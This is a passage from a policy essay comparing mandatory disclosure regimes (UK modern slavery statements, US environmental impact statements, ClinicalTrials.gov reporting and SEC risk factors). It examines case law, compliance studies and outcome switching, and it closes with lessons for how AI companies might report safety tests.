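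The government has since proposed to go beyond statements. On November 4, the business secretary told Parliament that a review had found the UK's framework "overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures" (Reynolds 2026, *Responsible Business Conduct*). He promised a law that would make businesses with a turnover above £350 million identify, assess and address the risks of labour exploitation in their supply chains. If a company neglected this duty and a regulator found that forced labour had gone into its goods, the regulator could order the goods off the market in Great Britain. Research funded by the British Academy, comparing British and Brazilian supply chains for timber and beef, gives this approach some support. It found that laws with punitive sanctions, such as Brazil's public blacklist of offending suppliers, lead companies to comply.

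The change of policy implies strong criticism of the 2015 design, but it isn't independent proof that the statements achieved nothing, because trade also played a part. Reynolds said the UK had fallen out of step with its trading partners, and the committee that questioned Shein notes that the US administration cited weak British safeguards to justify new tariffs. The due diligence law has yet to come before Parliament and would cover only the largest businesses. A company with a turnover of £100 million would still have to publish a statement but would have no duty to check its suppliers.

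## Environmental impact statements in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, resembles Britain's section 54 in requiring a document and leaving the decision to whoever publishes it. But under the American law, judges can reject the document, and the project may lose its approval as a result. A British company can comply with section 54 by publishing a statement that it took no steps. If an American federal agency published the equivalent about a new railway, opponents could challenge it in court and would probably win.

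The Act binds federal agencies. It affects companies when they need an agency's permission, for instance to dig a mine on federal land. Before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, the agency must write a "detailed statement", usually called an environmental impact statement. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition et al. v. Eagle County, Colorado, et al* (2025) reproduces the required topics as they stood before a 2023 amendment:

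- the environmental impact of the proposed action
- harm that the agency can't avoid if the action goes ahead
- alternatives
- how short-term uses of the environment relate to its long-term productivity
- any irreversible commitment of resources

The agency must also consult other agencies with relevant expertise. It publishes a draft, invites public comments and responds to them in the final version before making its decision.

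Most projects never get a full statement. If an agency isn't sure whether the effects would be significant, it can write a shorter environmental assessment. If the assessment finds no significant effect, the agency can go ahead without a statement. Routine actions that normally do little harm need neither document. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees the process, reports in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) that about 99% of reviews take one of these shorter routes.

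Opponents of a project can sue over the statement. A court can order more analysis or stop the work, but it can't forbid a project on the ground that it would harm the environment. On the scale of duties, the Act therefore combines a content requirement with adequacy review. The Act lists the topics a statement must cover but doesn't specify how much analysis of, for example, a deer herd is enough. Judges created most of the standard for adequacy. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group that dislikes this result, overstates the problem when it complains that one could read the Act and still have no idea what a statement must contain. External verification is largely missing, since judges read the agency's files and don't check its findings in the field.

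### How closely judges look

In 1978 a company called Methow Recreation applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, an undeveloped mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The US Forest Service wrote an impact statement of almost 150 pages, which compared five options, from no resort to one with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers. The agency predicted that 31 of 75 local species would decline and 24 would increase. It also listed ways to limit the harm, but described them as conceptual and promised the details later.

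Four organisations sued. A magistrate found the discussion of these measures just good enough, calling it "more - not much more - but more than a mere listing". A court of appeals disagreed and held that the Forest Service had to develop the measures before granting a permit, and to analyse the worst case for the deer if it couldn't get good information.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. An agency must discuss such measures in enough detail for readers to judge how serious the harm is, but it doesn't need a finished plan or a worst-case analysis. The Court wrote that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed - rather than unwise - agency action", so the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it had expected the whole herd to disappear.

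The Supreme Court thus let a fairly vague passage stand. But the statement also included a rival forecast, which no section 54 statement has to do. In comments on the draft, the state's game department had warned that the area's herd of more than 30,000 deer could shrink by over half. The Forest Service estimated a possible loss of 15%. It summarized the state's view in the main text, so any reader could see that two sets of experts disagreed, and by how much.

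In *Seven County*, seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves new railways held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and published a statement of over 3,600 pages. The board noted that the railway could lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but didn't fully analyse either effect. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and in 2023 a court of appeals cancelled both the statement and the board's approval for this reason.

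All eight justices who heard the case sided with the railway, although three did not join the majority's reasoning. The majority held that the board didn't have to study drilling and refining, because these were separate projects that it had no power to regulate. The majority also said that agencies should mostly decide how much detail a statement needs, and that courts should defer to any choice within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Even if a statement is deficient, a court needn't cancel the approval unless there is reason to think that a better statement might have led the agency to refuse the project.

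This moves the Act partway back towards a pure content requirement. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* welcomes the change and points out that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a challenger under the Act. The pressure on agencies came from lower courts, and some of it remains. ArentFox Schiff's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses* describes a December 2025 ruling that cancelled approvals for a forest project near Yellowstone National Park. The federal court found that the files lacked the specific analyses that this Act and two others require.

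### Longer statements and the fear of lawsuits

The majority in *Seven County* believed that earlier rulings had changed how agencies write. In a passage that the law firm Fredrikson quotes, it blamed the courts for "litigation-averse agencies" that prepare "ever longer" statements. Agencies do have good reason to expect lawsuits. Among 355 large transport and energy projects that completed a federal environmental study between 2010 and 2018, 28% of those that needed a full statement faced a lawsuit before construction. Nearly nine in ten of those disputes involved a claim under the Act. Solar projects were challenged most often, with almost two thirds ending up in court.

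The statements are long. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) reports page counts for 656 final statements. Excluding appendices, the average was 661 pages and the median was 447. The appendices averaged another 1,042 pages. The council's own regulations said that the text should normally be under 150 pages, or under 300 for unusually complex proposals. Only 7% of the documents had 150 pages or fewer. This comparison is a little harsh because the limit excluded contents pages, lists of authors and similar material. Without this material, 19% of the 2018 statements met the lower limit and 51% met the higher one.

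None of this shows why the documents are long. The Council on Environmental Quality mentions possible lawsuits as one factor, along with technical complexity, the needs of several agencies and other laws that require information, but didn't measure their effects. The average statement grew by 86 pages between draft and final version, and much of that was public comments and the agency's replies. Having to answer critics may make a statement more useful as well as longer.

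Preparation time is an even worse measure of defensiveness. The median fell from 3.6 years for statements published in 2019 to 2.2 years for those published in 2024. Most of that drop came before Congress set a two-year deadline in 2023, and all of it before *Seven County*. The figures also include pauses when nobody was working on the statement, for instance because a project had run out of money.

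Better evidence comes from asking the people who choose which document to write. Mortimer, Stern and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental and social risks*, combined interviews, a survey and court records. The interviews were with 25 staff at four federal agencies. The survey went to Forest Service team leaders who had recently reviewed recreation projects, and it asked those who had chosen a full statement over a short assessment for their main reasons. A co-author's summary in *NEPA for the 21st Century Papers* (2020) gives the results for 106 team leaders:

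| Reason for writing a full statement | Share who ranked it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Public interest or controversy | 72% |
| Likelihood of lawsuits and appeals | 49% |
| Likely environmental impacts | 31% |

The last reason is supposed to be the main one, if not the only one. Employees were blunter in some of the interviews, which the forestry blog post *Science Friday* reproduces. One said the agency's lawyers pushed for full statements because these were easier to defend. Another advised colleagues to start a full statement if they had "more than a 30% suspicion" that someone would stop them or threaten to sue over a shorter document.

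The lawyers may have been wrong that full statements hold up better in court than short assessments. Mortimer and colleagues examined lawsuits filed against the Forest Service between 1989 and 2006 and found that full statements did no better. They concluded that fear of litigation was probably producing a lot of unnecessary analysis. But if staff save full statements for the most controversial projects, those statements face the most determined opponents, and an equal success rate could mean that the extra analysis helped.

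The study also measured only the choice of document, not the writing in it. Its remark that excessive analysis commonly produces "unintelligible documents" refers to earlier publications. There is therefore good evidence that staff do more analysis when they expect a lawsuit, but weaker evidence that expecting one makes them write it up badly. *NEPA for the 21st Century Papers*, by a former Forest Service employee, describes a plausible mechanism: once a group with a history of suing raises serious concerns, staff write for a judge instead of the public, and a judge wants much more explanation.

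Staff don't seem to regard protection from litigation as the main purpose of a review. *The meaning of the National Environmental Policy Act* (Stern, Predmore and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of 3,321 Forest Service employees who worked on environmental reviews. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated public disclosure of environmental analyses highest among the purposes of a review, at 6.3. Protection from litigation scored 3.5, second from the bottom, though opinions varied more on this than on any other purpose. Specialists who did the daily work rated it higher than advisers and senior managers did. These answers don't contradict Mortimer and colleagues, because they concern what reviews should achieve rather than what drove decisions in practice.

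### Did agencies learn anything?

In *Robertson*, the Supreme Court explained that the Act was supposed to make agencies examine consequences before spending money, so that they wouldn't overlook an important effect and discover it afterward. This is a claim about private learning, and one way to test it is to check whether the agencies' forecasts came true.

An audit published in 1987 compared 239 forecasts from 29 statements, chosen to represent a cross-section, with what actually happened. It found few forecasts that were clearly wrong and even fewer effects that nobody had predicted. But only 30% of the forecasts were close to what happened without any qualification, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were so vague. For example, a forecast that a dam "may affect" fish will be right whether or not the fish die.

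The invented AI company's second text had the same problem, since no test score could have contradicted it. Lawsuits were possible throughout, so adequacy review evidently didn't force agencies to make precise predictions. However, the audit is an imperfect measure of what the agencies knew, because a biologist may have had a definite number in mind and left it out. The auditors also had poor data, because in many cases nobody had measured the effects properly.

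The Act doesn't require agencies to take such measurements, which is the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen's main criticism of it in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002). He argues that the Act requires a comprehensive forecast when an agency knows least about a project's effects, and then rewards the agency for not following up. Agencies spend money on prediction that could pay for monitoring. An agency that never compares its forecasts with the results can't learn which of its methods work. *Review of NEPA Decisions*, a survey of research on the Forest Service, also notes that compliance can strain an agency's capacity. In 2006 the service spent $365 million on nearly 6,000 reviews.

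Serge Taylor had taken a more favourable view in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984). To write statements that could survive a legal challenge, agencies had to hire biologists and other specialists they had not employed before. These specialists could warn managers that a weak analysis would lose in court, which gave them influence they would not have had as ordinary advisers. On this account, agencies learn in meetings long before publication, and an audit of the final text would miss most of that learning.

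The Forest Service survey contains support for both of them. Nearly 8,000 employees took part in reviews in 2006, and Stern and colleagues found that specialists on review teams could feel obliged to advocate for their subject, as Taylor's theory requires. But an employee with 30 years' experience had known "only a handful" of senior officials who really used the process to improve their decisions, while most saw it as something to get through. Another warned that the whole process would be in danger if specialists felt pressure to reach a certain conclusion. Managers answered for measurable targets, such as the amount of timber harvested, and specialists' warnings about owls didn't help them meet those targets.

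Fear of outsiders can also affect what an agency teaches its staff. In *NEPA for the 21st Century Papers*, a former employee recalls that the department's lawyers didn't like to put things in writing, and that a training document on when the Act applies took months or even years to produce. This is one person's memory, but litigation holds raise the same worry in companies.

For *Risk tradeoffs in adaptive ecosystem management* (2014), Stern, Martin and colleagues later interviewed people involved in five Forest Service reviews. The risk of damaging the agency's relationships with outsiders dominated their decisions about the process. This concern may lead staff to listen to a hostile expert or to avoid an awkward subject.

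### Projects changed to avoid a full statement

Some of the Act's best effects may occur in projects that never get a full impact statement. Suppose the Forest Service plans a road across a stream where trout spawn. A short assessment shows that mud from the road would probably do significant damage, so the service would have to write a full statement, which would take perhaps two or three years. The service moves the road uphill, finds that the damage would be minor, and goes ahead without a full statement.

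Here the agency learned about the trout and changed its plan. Karkkainen criticized the statements themselves but thought such changes were an important and underrated benefit of the Act. The public gets a fairly short document about a road that harms no fish, and may never hear much about the original plan. The 99% of reviews that avoid a full statement don't show how common such cases are, since most of those reviews probably covered routine actions that never needed one.

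The threshold also creates a temptation to leave the road where it is and make the forecast more optimistic. This is risky because courts can review a finding of no significant effect, but it is possible. Once an agency has accepted that it must write a full statement, avoiding one is no longer a reason to keep the damage small. An employee whom Mortimer and colleagues interviewed said that if people insisted on a full statement, "I'm going to go for the gusto and have some significant impacts."

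### The reforms of 2023 and 2025

Congress tried to shorten the statements in 2023. It generally limited them to 150 pages and gave agencies two years to finish them, unless the agencies extend the deadline. The council's regulations already had a 150-page limit, which agencies mostly ignored, but the new limit is in the Act itself.

The page limit doesn't count appendices. Liptak's *Supreme Court Poised to Curb Scope of Environmental Reviews* reports that a lawyer mentioned this during the *Seven County* hearing, and that Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned him not to try the same trick with the Court's own limits. The average appendix was already longer than the average statement before the limit. An agency worried about lawsuits can move the detail it includes for legal protection into an appendix. The main text may still become easier to read, which would benefit the public even if the agency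 does just as much work.

The changes in 2025 went further. In April, the government replaced the council's regulations, which had bound all agencies since the 1970s, with guidance. Agencies had until February 2026 to revise their own procedures. *Seven County* was decided in May. A law passed in July lets a project's sponsor pay 125% of the cost of a review to get a full statement within a year or a short assessment within 180 days.

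Removing the regulations affects what impact statements contain as well as how quickly agencies complete them. In *Robertson*, the Court found that the Act only implies a duty to discuss ways of limiting harm, and it relied on the regulations for an explicit one. Agencies can keep such a duty in their own procedures, but they may differ in how much they require.

If the theory of defensive length is right and judges caused agencies to write too much, statements should shrink now that judges defer to agencies. But page limits, deadlines, new procedures and the Court's ruling all encourage shorter statements, and all came within about two years. If statements are shorter in 2027, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

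### Why a document can be both long and vague

The timing of court review helps to explain why the same system produced both hundreds of pages of analysis and forecasts too vague to be wrong. Judges usually rule before the project is built, so they can ask whether the agency considered a subject but not whether its forecast was right. An agency can lose the case by omitting a subject, but by the time a forecast turns out to be wrong, the case is normally over. The safest course for an agency is to cover every subject that an opponent might raise and commit itself to little about each.

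Under the same rule, a statement can be rejected because the agency failed to investigate. A federal agency therefore can't avoid bad news by not testing as easily as the AI company in the worked example could. Section 54 also has no equivalent of the council's former regulations, which required an agency that lacked information about a foreseeable and serious harm to summarize the existing scientific evidence and evaluate the harm by generally accepted methods.

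Courts also review a document only if someone sues. The survey of team leaders suggests that agencies write the most thorough documents for the most controversial projects, which aren't necessarily the most harmful ones. Solar farms attract more lawsuits than pipelines. A serious hazard with no organised opponents may get a brief assessment that nobody outside the agency reads.

Opponents who do sue have power because the project often has to wait for the case to end. The board approved the Utah railway in December 2021, and construction still hadn't begun when the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025. Even a lawsuit that eventually fails can therefore be expensive, which gives agencies equally strong reasons to take opponents seriously and to write with a judge in mind. SB 53 doesn't require an AI company to get approval before it releases a model, so critics can't hold up the release by challenging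 an approval.

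## Clinical trial registries

Federal agencies can write environmental forecasts too vague to be wrong, and the law doesn't make them check the forecasts later. Clinical trial registries address both weaknesses. Before researchers test a treatment on volunteers, they record in a public database what they intend to measure. When the trial is over, they add the results next to the plan, in tables with a fixed layout.

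In the early 2000s, several drug companies turned out to know things about their products that doctors didn't. Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, recount that GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit in 2004 over suppressed trial results showing that its antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics also accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that painkillers such as Vioxx raised the risk of heart disease. These companies had already done the testing, so a disclosure law only needed to make them share what they knew.

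### How a trial gets into the registry

ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest registry in the world, is part of the US National Library of Medicine. A 1997 law created it for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first participant. If they didn't, the committee's member journals would not publish the findings.

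Congress added a duty to publish results in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007. The duty covers trials of FDA-regulated drugs and medical devices that have some link to the United States and are past the earliest phase of testing. The sponsor (the company, university or other body in charge of the trial) must submit the results within one year of the last participant's final check-up for the main outcome. For a decade, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. The government published a detailed rule in 2016, which took effect in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018.

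At registration, the sponsor fills in fields for the trial's purpose, design, locations and eligibility criteria. It also names a primary outcome, which is the main thing the trial will measure, and any secondary outcomes, with a time for measuring each. Zarin, Tse and colleagues (2011), in *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, describe the tables that the sponsor must complete afterwards:

- how many participants started, finished and dropped out
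- the age, sex and other characteristics of each group
- the result for every primary and secondary outcome, with any statistical tests
- all serious adverse events, meaning serious harms to participants during the trial, and any other adverse event that affected more than 5% of a group

Software checks the entries for gaps and contradictions, and then a member of the registry's staff reads them. The staff send back entries with impossible values, such as an average of 263 hours of sleep a day, and entries too vague to interpret, such as an outcome described only as "clinical evaluation of adverse events, laboratory parameters, and imaging". But they have no independent source of data, so they can't tell whether a plausible value is correct.

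On the scale of duties, this is a content requirement with a narrow form of adequacy review. The staff judge whether an educated reader could understand the entry, but not whether the trial was well designed. No outside party verifies the numbers. The advance commitment doesn't fit on the scale, because it concerns when a sponsor has to write something down rather than how strictly anyone examines it.

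### Late and missing results

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, measured how often sponsors obey the law. They downloaded the whole registry and used its public fields to work out which trials the 2017 rule covered. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials, excluding those with official permission for a delay. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 41% of them, and on time or late for 64%. The other 1,523 trials had no results in the registry.

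This is poor compliance with a clear legal duty, but the duty does seem to have had an effect, because submissions rose sharply as the one-year deadline approached. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* gives a rough idea of reporting without a legal duty. In October 2020, about 90% of the universities' trials had no results in the registry more than a year after completion, and the American law covered only four of those trials. The universities may have published many of the results in journals, so the comparison probably overstates the law's effect.

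Results have also become available sooner, at least in oncology. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* examined 12,240 cancer trials. Of those completed in or before 2007, 5% had reported results in the registry or a journal within two years, compared with 39% of those completed in 2017. Reporting rose in journals as well as in the registry, so the law can't explain all of the increase.

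Opinions differ on why so many results are missing. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in April 2026 that companies were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026), two lawyers who write about the agency, instead attribute most failures to missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who was responsible. In some cases, the original sponsor no longer exists.

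The figures from DeVito and colleagues mostly support the lawyers. The odds of reporting on time were almost 12 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. A large company has as much reason to hide a bad result as a small one, but it is more likely to employ staff to fill in the forms. Companies also did better than universities, and trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31% reported on time. But once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, which fits Makary's view better. The registry doesn't show whether the missing results were worse than the published ones.

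### A fine that nobody has paid

The FDA has strong powers on paper. It first sends a sponsor a private warning, called a Pre-Notice, and may then issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance. A sponsor that doesn't correct the problem within 30 days of the Notice can be fined up to $10,000 a day and, in principle, criminally prosecuted.

In practice, the FDA seldom gets that far. Wicks and Clissold counted 232 Pre-Notices between 2013 and April 2026, and eight formal Notices since 2021. In July 2026, the FDA's online list of Notices still showed no fines. When the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned for tougher enforcement, the FDA agreed to publish its Pre-Notices but refused the request for fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

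The few formal Notices seem to work. A paper by the campaign group UAEM found that the first five were highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. Five is a small number, and the agency may have picked cases it expected to win. Still, the finding suggests that sponsors can often report when pressed.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders asking for voluntary compliance to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. It made the reminders public on April 13 and reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no reported results (FDA, 2026). That is somewhat better than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, although the two analyses selected trials differently. The agency sent two more noncompliance letters in October, to the companies Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack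 of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

Outsiders have done some of the enforcement. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run from the University of Oxford, lists overdue trials by name, ranks their sponsors and estimates the fines that the government could have imposed. It was still publishing updates in November 2026. Software can do most of the checking because a results table is either there or missing, whereas investors who built a similar ranking from modern slavery statements had to judge the quality of the prose.

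### Vague outcomes and switched outcomes

A sponsor can submit everything on time and still mislead readers by replacing the registered main outcome with another one, a practice known as outcome switching. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure 20 outcomes. By the usual statistical standard, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit through luck. If the outcomes are independent, researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results could present the drug as a success in about 40% of trials (1 − 0.975²⁰), compared with 2.5% if they had to name it beforehand. The difference is usually smaller in real trials because outcomes overlap.

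Registration only prevents switching if the registered outcome is specific. Zarin and colleagues took 100 registered trials at random in 2010 and sorted their first primary outcomes into four levels of detail:

| What the sponsor specified | Example | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Only the general area | Anxiety | 36% |
| Also the measuring instrument | Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale | 25% |
| Also the figure calculated for each participant | Change in score since the start of the trial | 26% |
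| Also how to combine the figures for a group | Share of participants whose score fell by at least half | 13% |

A sponsor that registers its outcome only as "anxiety" can try several scales, time points and cut-offs, and report whichever gives the best result. When it fills in the results table, it has to specify which ones it used, but by then it has seen the results.

Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, compared registry entries with published articles for 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. Leading journals had published the trials in 2008, three years after the editors' rule. Only 147 were adequately registered, meaning before the end of the trial and with a clear primary outcome, and 89 were not registered at all. Of those 147, 31% showed some discrepancy between the registered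 and published outcomes. Mathieu and colleagues could tell what the change favoured in 23 cases, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result, an imbalance that honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, looked for outcome switching as it happened by monitoring new trials in five leading medical journals that had endorsed standards for correct reporting. They wrote to the journals about each of the 58 trials they considered misreported. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that the project's 67 trials left out 354 outcomes specified in advance and added 357 new ones without disclosure, or about five of each per trial. These counts include secondary outcomes, many of which may not have mattered much, so they can't be compared directly with the 31%.

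Later studies of primary outcomes suggest that the problem persists. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) found a change in 33% of 389 trials that had registered a clear outcome in time. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found major discrepancies in 27% of 285 trials of treatments for digestive and liver diseases. The samples come from different journals and specialties, so they can't show a trend, but they give no sign of a large improvement since 2008.

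Vague registration also persists. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* (2018), 13% of 413 trials had registered a primary outcome too poorly specified to compare with the published article, so they don't count as having switched outcomes. A researcher who registers "anxiety" and then picks a convenient scale therefore gets a better record than one who registers a precise measure and openly changes it. If journals punished switching more harshly without also rejecting vague entries, they would give researchers another reason to be vague.

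Journals could make more use of the information they have. They made registration a condition of publication, but a study cited by Riveros and colleagues found that only 34% of peer reviewers had looked at a trial's registry entry. Anyone who compared two public documents could have seen most of the discrepancies in these studies.

### Harms that journal articles leave out

For the effect of structured fields, the best comparison is between two accounts of the same trial. Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013), in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, drew a random sample of 600 drug trials with results in the registry. Half of the eligible trials had no journal article at all. For 202 others, Riveros and colleagues compared the registry entry with the article and checked whether each contained the basic figures that another researcher would need:

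| Complete figures on | In the registry | In the journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse events | 99% | 63% |
| Adverse events in general | 73% | 45% |
| Whether the treatment worked | 79% | 69% |
| Participants who started, dropped out and were analysed | 64% | 48% |

The gap is widest for harms, which sponsors have the most reason to play down. Both documents report the same trial, so a difference in the quality of the research can't explain it. Riveros and colleagues suggest that the template reminds researchers what to report, and that the staff checks may also help. A journal article is a narrative with limited space, so readers may not notice that a list of side effects is missing, but in the registry the omission would leave an empty table.

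The comparison also shows that sponsors seem to give only the information the form calls for. Only 1% of the registry entries said how many people the researchers had considered for the trial, compared with 65% of the articles. That number matters because a drug tested on a carefully chosen group may work less well in ordinary patients. Almost every sponsor that didn't list all the less serious harms reported only the most common ones, in line with the law's 5% threshold.

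The study is biased in the registry's favour because it included only trials whose sponsors had posted results. Sponsors that ignored the law would have scored zero. A complete results table can also be wrong. *Reporting discrepancies between the ClinicalTrials.gov results database* compared the registry entries and journal articles for 110 trials and found different values for the primary outcome in 20% of them. Readers can't tell from the discrepancy which value is right, but without the registry they wouldn't know the discrepancy existed.

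### Fewer positive results after 2000

If advance commitments stop researchers from choosing flattering outcomes, positive results should become rarer. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

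Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall in positive results. The later trials might have compared new drugs with effective older ones rather than with a placebo (a dummy treatment), but about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. Journals might have become more willing to publish negative results, but the institute's large trials are nearly always published. Industry influence should have led to more positive results.

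Other changes are harder to rule out. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an extra benefit. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say that their comparison can't establish cause. Their table of trials adds another reason for doubt, because 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000. Researchers on some of those trials may have registered an outcome when the trial was already well under way. Registering that late could still stop them from choosing a new outcome at the end, but it is a weaker commitment than the editors' rule requires.

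The study's most persuasive finding is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If their researchers had been free to choose which outcome to emphasize after seeing the results, about half of the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the rate before 2000. This comparison doesn't depend on how medicine changed over the years, but it assumes that earlier researchers used that freedom. The study supports this assumption only indirectly, by reporting that 23% of the earlier articles never identified a primary outcome.

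A disclosure rule for clinical trials may improve what companies learn as well as what the public learns. Researchers who search 20 outcomes for a good one can fool themselves as easily as their readers, and a company that believes a lucky result may spend years developing a drug that doesn't work. Fixing the primary outcome in advance gives the company a more reliable test of its own product.

Unfavorable trial results can also be worth a lot to the public. One of the later trials, part of the Women's Health Initiative, found that a hormone treatment for women after menopause increased heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic analysis that estimated the trial returned about $140 for every dollar invested.

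### Which drugs companies test

All of these studies compare documents, so they can't show whether mandatory reporting changed which drugs companies started, continued or dropped. There are reasons to expect some effect, but its direction is uncertain.

A drug company has less opportunity for strategic ignorance than the AI company in the worked example, because it can't sell a new drug in the United States without trials that support the drug's safety and effectiveness. The duty to publish is more likely to discourage optional trials of drugs already on sale, such as a comparison that might favor a competitor's drug.

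Zarin and colleagues explain that the original law required results only for products that the FDA had approved for some use. A company that abandoned a failed, unapproved drug could keep the results to itself, and a competitor could then repeat the failed experiment on new volunteers. Under the later rule, sponsors can get a certificate that delays publication for unapproved products, but only for a limited time. In September 2019, 666 trials whose results would otherwise have been due had such a certificate.

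Publishing failures earlier could help competitors learn from them and drop similar drugs sooner. But it could also tempt each competitor to wait for someone else to pay for the first trial. To separate these effects, economists would have to follow individual drug projects over time and compare those the law covers with those it doesn't. Counting registry entries wouldn't be enough, because the law changed which trials sponsors registered and perhaps which ones they ran.

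Regulators can also order the test itself. The FDA sometimes approves a drug on the understanding that the company will carry out further studies. RAPS's *Study*, a news report from a professional society for regulatory staff, describes research showing that companies completed these studies for nearly nine out of ten drugs that had them and published the vast majority of the results. This is much better than the 64% for trials in general, but these companies had just won approval for a drug and were probably larger and better organised than the average sponsor.

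### Committing before the result is known

Registration makes it easier for outsiders to tell when results are missing. DeVito and colleagues could count 1,523 missing sets of results because each trial had an entry in the registry. A sponsor can still withhold results, but it can't easily pretend it never ran the trial. By contrast, outsiders can't count the factory inspections that a clothing company left out of its modern slavery statement, because they don't know how many there were.

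A commitment also fixes the standard of success before the sponsor knows which standard would make its results look best. Someone who writes a report afterwards decides what to emphasise after seeing the results, and even an honest author will find reasons to prefer the better numbers.

The invented AI company did something similar when it set a threshold of 60% before its virology test. But outsiders can't verify that the threshold came first. If the company had registered its test questions, the threshold and the follow-up study that a high score would call for, readers could check the date and ask a year later where the follow-up was. They could also compare the plan with the company's text about rigorous evaluation and more easily notice how vague that text is.

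A registry of AI safety tests would be easier to evade than a clinical trial registry. A drug trial takes months or years and involves volunteers, doctors and clinics, so it is hard to run one secretly and register it afterwards. An AI company can put 120 questions to a model in an afternoon, see the score and then register the test as if it hadn't been run. It could also run ten versions and register only the one with the most favourable result. Registration would work better for slow studies with outside participants, such as an experiment on whether novices do better laboratory work with a model's help. For quick tests, an outside organisation could withhold the questions until the company had registered its threshold.

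## Risk factors in company annual reports

In the risk-factor section of its annual report, a drug company describes in prose whatever might go wrong with its business. Its lawyers have far more freedom over this wording than over a trial registry entry, which gives numbers about one experiment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted a rule in 2005 that required most listed companies to include this section and discuss the most significant factors that made investing in them speculative or risky. The SEC also told them to be concise and to leave out risks that any company could face.

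Many companies did neither. In 2020 the SEC began requiring companies to add a short summary if the section runs past 15 pages, and to put generic risks at the end under their own heading. In effect, the rule permits boilerplate. On the scale of duties, the risk-factor rule is a content requirement with a little adequacy review, because SEC staff read some filings and send companies comments. They don't investigate whether a company has left out its worst problem.

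### Why companies list everything

A 1995 law gave companies an incentive to disclose risks voluntarily before the SEC required it, as *Shift from Voluntary to Mandatory Disclosure of Risk Factors* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) explains. If a company predicts that sales will grow by 15% and they grow by 3%, shareholders may sue and say it misled them. Under the safe harbor in the law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, the company can defeat such a claim if it labelled the prediction as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the results differ. Even without a good warning, the company wins unless the shareholders prove that it knew the forecast was false.

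Suppose a maker of electric bicycles forecasts 15% growth in April. It could attach this warning:

> We buy 90% of our batteries from one supplier. It missed two deliveries in March, and a third would stop our main production line.

Or it could attach this one:

> We depend on third parties, and any delay, shortage, dispute, natural disaster, pandemic or other event could materially harm our business.

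The first is much more useful to an investor, but it also gives a hostile lawyer a date, a fact and an obvious reason to ask why the company still forecast 15%. The second covers more possible disasters, which matters because the negotiators who finished the 1995 Act explained that a warning needn't name the factor that ends up making the forecast wrong. Few lawyers would advise shortening the list, because adding a risk has almost no downside and leaving one out could lose a lawsuit.

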